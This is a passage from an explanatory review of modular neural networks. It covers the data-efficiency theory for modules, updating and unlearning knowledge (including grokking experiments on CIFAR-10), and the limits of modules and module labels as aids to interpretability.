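### How modules could save data

Modules could also reduce how much training data a network needs. Suppose an output depends on one number, and ten examples spread over its range are enough to learn the relationship. If the output depends on six numbers that can interact in any way, covering every combination at the same spacing takes a million (10⁶) examples. But if the output is just the sum of six separate functions of one number each, six modules, one for each function, could in principle learn it from roughly 60 examples.

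Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, develop a mathematical theory of this effect. Their modular network has the form

*ŷ*(*x*) = (1/√*K*) Σ *ŷⱼ*(*Uⱼ*ᵀ*x*), summed over *K* modules

where *x* contains *m* numbers and *Uⱼ* reduces them to a few numbers for module *j*. In a network without modules, the number of examples needed to reach a given error grows exponentially with *m*. In the modular network, it can stay the same however large *m* is.

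The proof depends on strong assumptions. It treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which is common in theoretical work but isn't true of real networks. It also assumes that each module receives only a few numbers, that the network adds up the modules' outputs, and that the task divides in the same way. An ordinary expert in a language model, however, reads the whole residual stream, which usually contains thousands of numbers. Boopathy and colleagues expect routing to bring a similar benefit only to the extent that it lets modules work with low-dimensional inputs. Predicting a sentence also isn't obviously a sum of separate problems, since its grammar, facts and social setting can all affect the same word.

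Modular networks are also difficult to train. On an artificial task built from sine waves, which fits the theory's form exactly, an ordinary modular network needed more data than a network without modules. In a nonlinear version of the task, the modular network did better, with a test error of 0.56 against 1.30. To help modules specialize, Boopathy and colleagues developed a method that chooses each module's inputs before the main training begins, looking for inputs that would let the modules fit the data with small weights. Networks trained this way did better than both other kinds of network, and on a task with several photographs side by side, each module started out sensitive to a single photograph. The amount of data needed still grew with the number of inputs.

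So the theory describes what a well-divided network could achieve, not what ordinary training produces. Mittal and colleagues found the same gap between modules with correct assignments and modules whose roles had to be learned.

### Updating and forgetting

If all of a model's knowledge of tax law were in one module, developers could retrain that module when the law changed and leave the rest alone. Separate weights would prevent the new training from interfering with old skills. However, Csordás and colleagues caution that the partial separation they found between addition and multiplication might not be enough to prevent interference.

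Facts are hard to update in isolation. Mahowald and colleagues give the example of a new US president, which requires a model to learn the new name and that the previous president is now a former one, while thousands of other facts stay the same. If the facts that change are spread over several modules, retraining only one could leave the model contradicting itself. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* recommends modular agents partly because they are easier to upgrade, but acknowledges that designers then have to coordinate the parts and keep errors from spreading between them.

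Removing knowledge is the opposite kind of update. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, studied whether it becomes easier after grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to do well on new data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tried to make them forget some of the training images from two categories. One unlearning method, SCRUB, trains a model to keep matching its old answers on the images it should remember and to move away from them on the rest. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of one type of network when it had to forget 15% of the images in those categories:

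| Images | Before grokking | Then after SCRUB | After grokking | Then after SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 73.7 | 73.1 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| To keep | 79.3 | 78.5 | 100 | 89.7 |
| To forget | 86.3 | 85.4 | 100 | 79.5 |

Before grokking, SCRUB changed almost nothing. After grokking, it lowered accuracy on the unwanted images to roughly the level for new images, as expected if the effect of training on them had been removed. But the grokked network also lost about ten points of accuracy on the images meant to be retained, while the earlier network lost less than one. The grokked network was still more accurate afterward, mainly because it had started out more accurate. In this comparison, Liang and Li's claim that grokking reduces collateral damage holds for new images but not for retained ones.

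They attribute the cleaner forgetting to modularity, but they only compared the weight changes computed from the two sets of images and did not look for separate circuits. In the same type of network, the similarity between these changes was 0.999 before grokking and 0.426 afterwards, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. More nearly perpendicular changes should interfere less, as in the earlier arithmetic and grammar example. But they can still involve the same weights, so the lower similarity doesn't establish that the network has modules. Similarity might also fall because a network that already gets every training image right has only small, image-specific errors left to correct.

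The experiment on a language model is weaker evidence. Liang and Li fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on profiles of invented authors, but it did not grok. They instead compared examples it learned early with ones it learned late, and found that it could forget the early ones more easily, but the early examples may have been easier. Grokking also took five to six times as much training in their image experiments, so it isn't a practical way to prepare a model for updates.

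GRAM and FlexOlmo provide better evidence for the updating argument, because their developers put knowledge in known places and then deleted it with little effect on other subjects. Adding or correcting knowledge has been tested less, and Wang and colleagues did not report whether retraining some of EMO's experts harmed other subjects.

### Smaller parts and fewer connections

Modules could make a model easier to interpret by giving researchers smaller parts to study, fewer interactions to trace and a visible sign of which part is in use. For example, if a model has 100 components and each can affect every later one, there are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 possible connections. Splitting the components into ten isolated groups of ten would reduce this to 10 × 45 = 450, and letting each group send one signal to every later group would add 45.

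Systems made of separate programs come closest to this ideal. In the Leeds office example, anyone can read the line of code that the model sends to the interpreter and see whether a mistake began there.

Modules inside a transformer exchange vectors through the residual stream, so one module can affect another but doesn't have to. For example, if module A writes only to the first of two numbers in the stream, it has no direct effect on module B when B reads only the second number, but it does when B reads their sum. Real streams carry many overlapping features, so researchers have to measure how much modules affect each other, even when the modules pass a removal test.

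The record of which experts ran in a mixture of experts is also a limited guide to how the model produces an answer. In EMO, this record often indicates a document's topic, but an expert can run without affecting the answer much. Attention and any shared expert run on every token, so the record can't show which of their abilities the model is using.

### Opaque modules and misleading labels

A module can also be as hard to understand as a whole model. In the theory of Boopathy and colleagues, each module can be a neural network of any design, because the benefit comes from the module's input, not from how it works. Size alone can also make a module hard to understand. The total and active parameter counts of Command A+ imply that the 16 Arabic experts that passed the removal test contain about 26 billion parameters across all layers, more than three times the size of the largest model in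 Hanna and colleagues' study of circuits. Researchers who find this module know where to look, but they still have to work out how it handles Arabic. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues address this problem more directly, since their circuits are small enough to follow step by step, but they require a very large amount of compute.

People may also mislabel a module. In one example network from Mittal and colleagues, one module was never active and another handled two rules, so anyone who assumed one rule per module would have described both incorrectly. Ordinary text has no list of rules that would reveal such a mistake.

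A label can be too broad even if it passes a removal test. Csordás and colleagues found weights in image classifiers that mattered almost exclusively for one category. When they removed the weights for "airplane", the network tended to mistake airplanes for birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. The network could apparently still detect features that the three categories share, so the removed weights were needed to tell airplanes from similar pictures rather than for all of airplane recognition. Similarly, MiCRo's replies became less empathetic without its social expert, but that doesn't show that the expert does all of the model's social reasoning.

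A useful label for part of a network should predict what that part will do in a new situation. Csordás and colleagues tested networks for addition and multiplication with only the addition weights left. When the input specified multiplication, the feedforward network usually added the numbers anyway, as the label "adder" would predict. The recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers instead, so the label did not predict its behavior on multiplication inputs, even though its addition weights were enough for addition.
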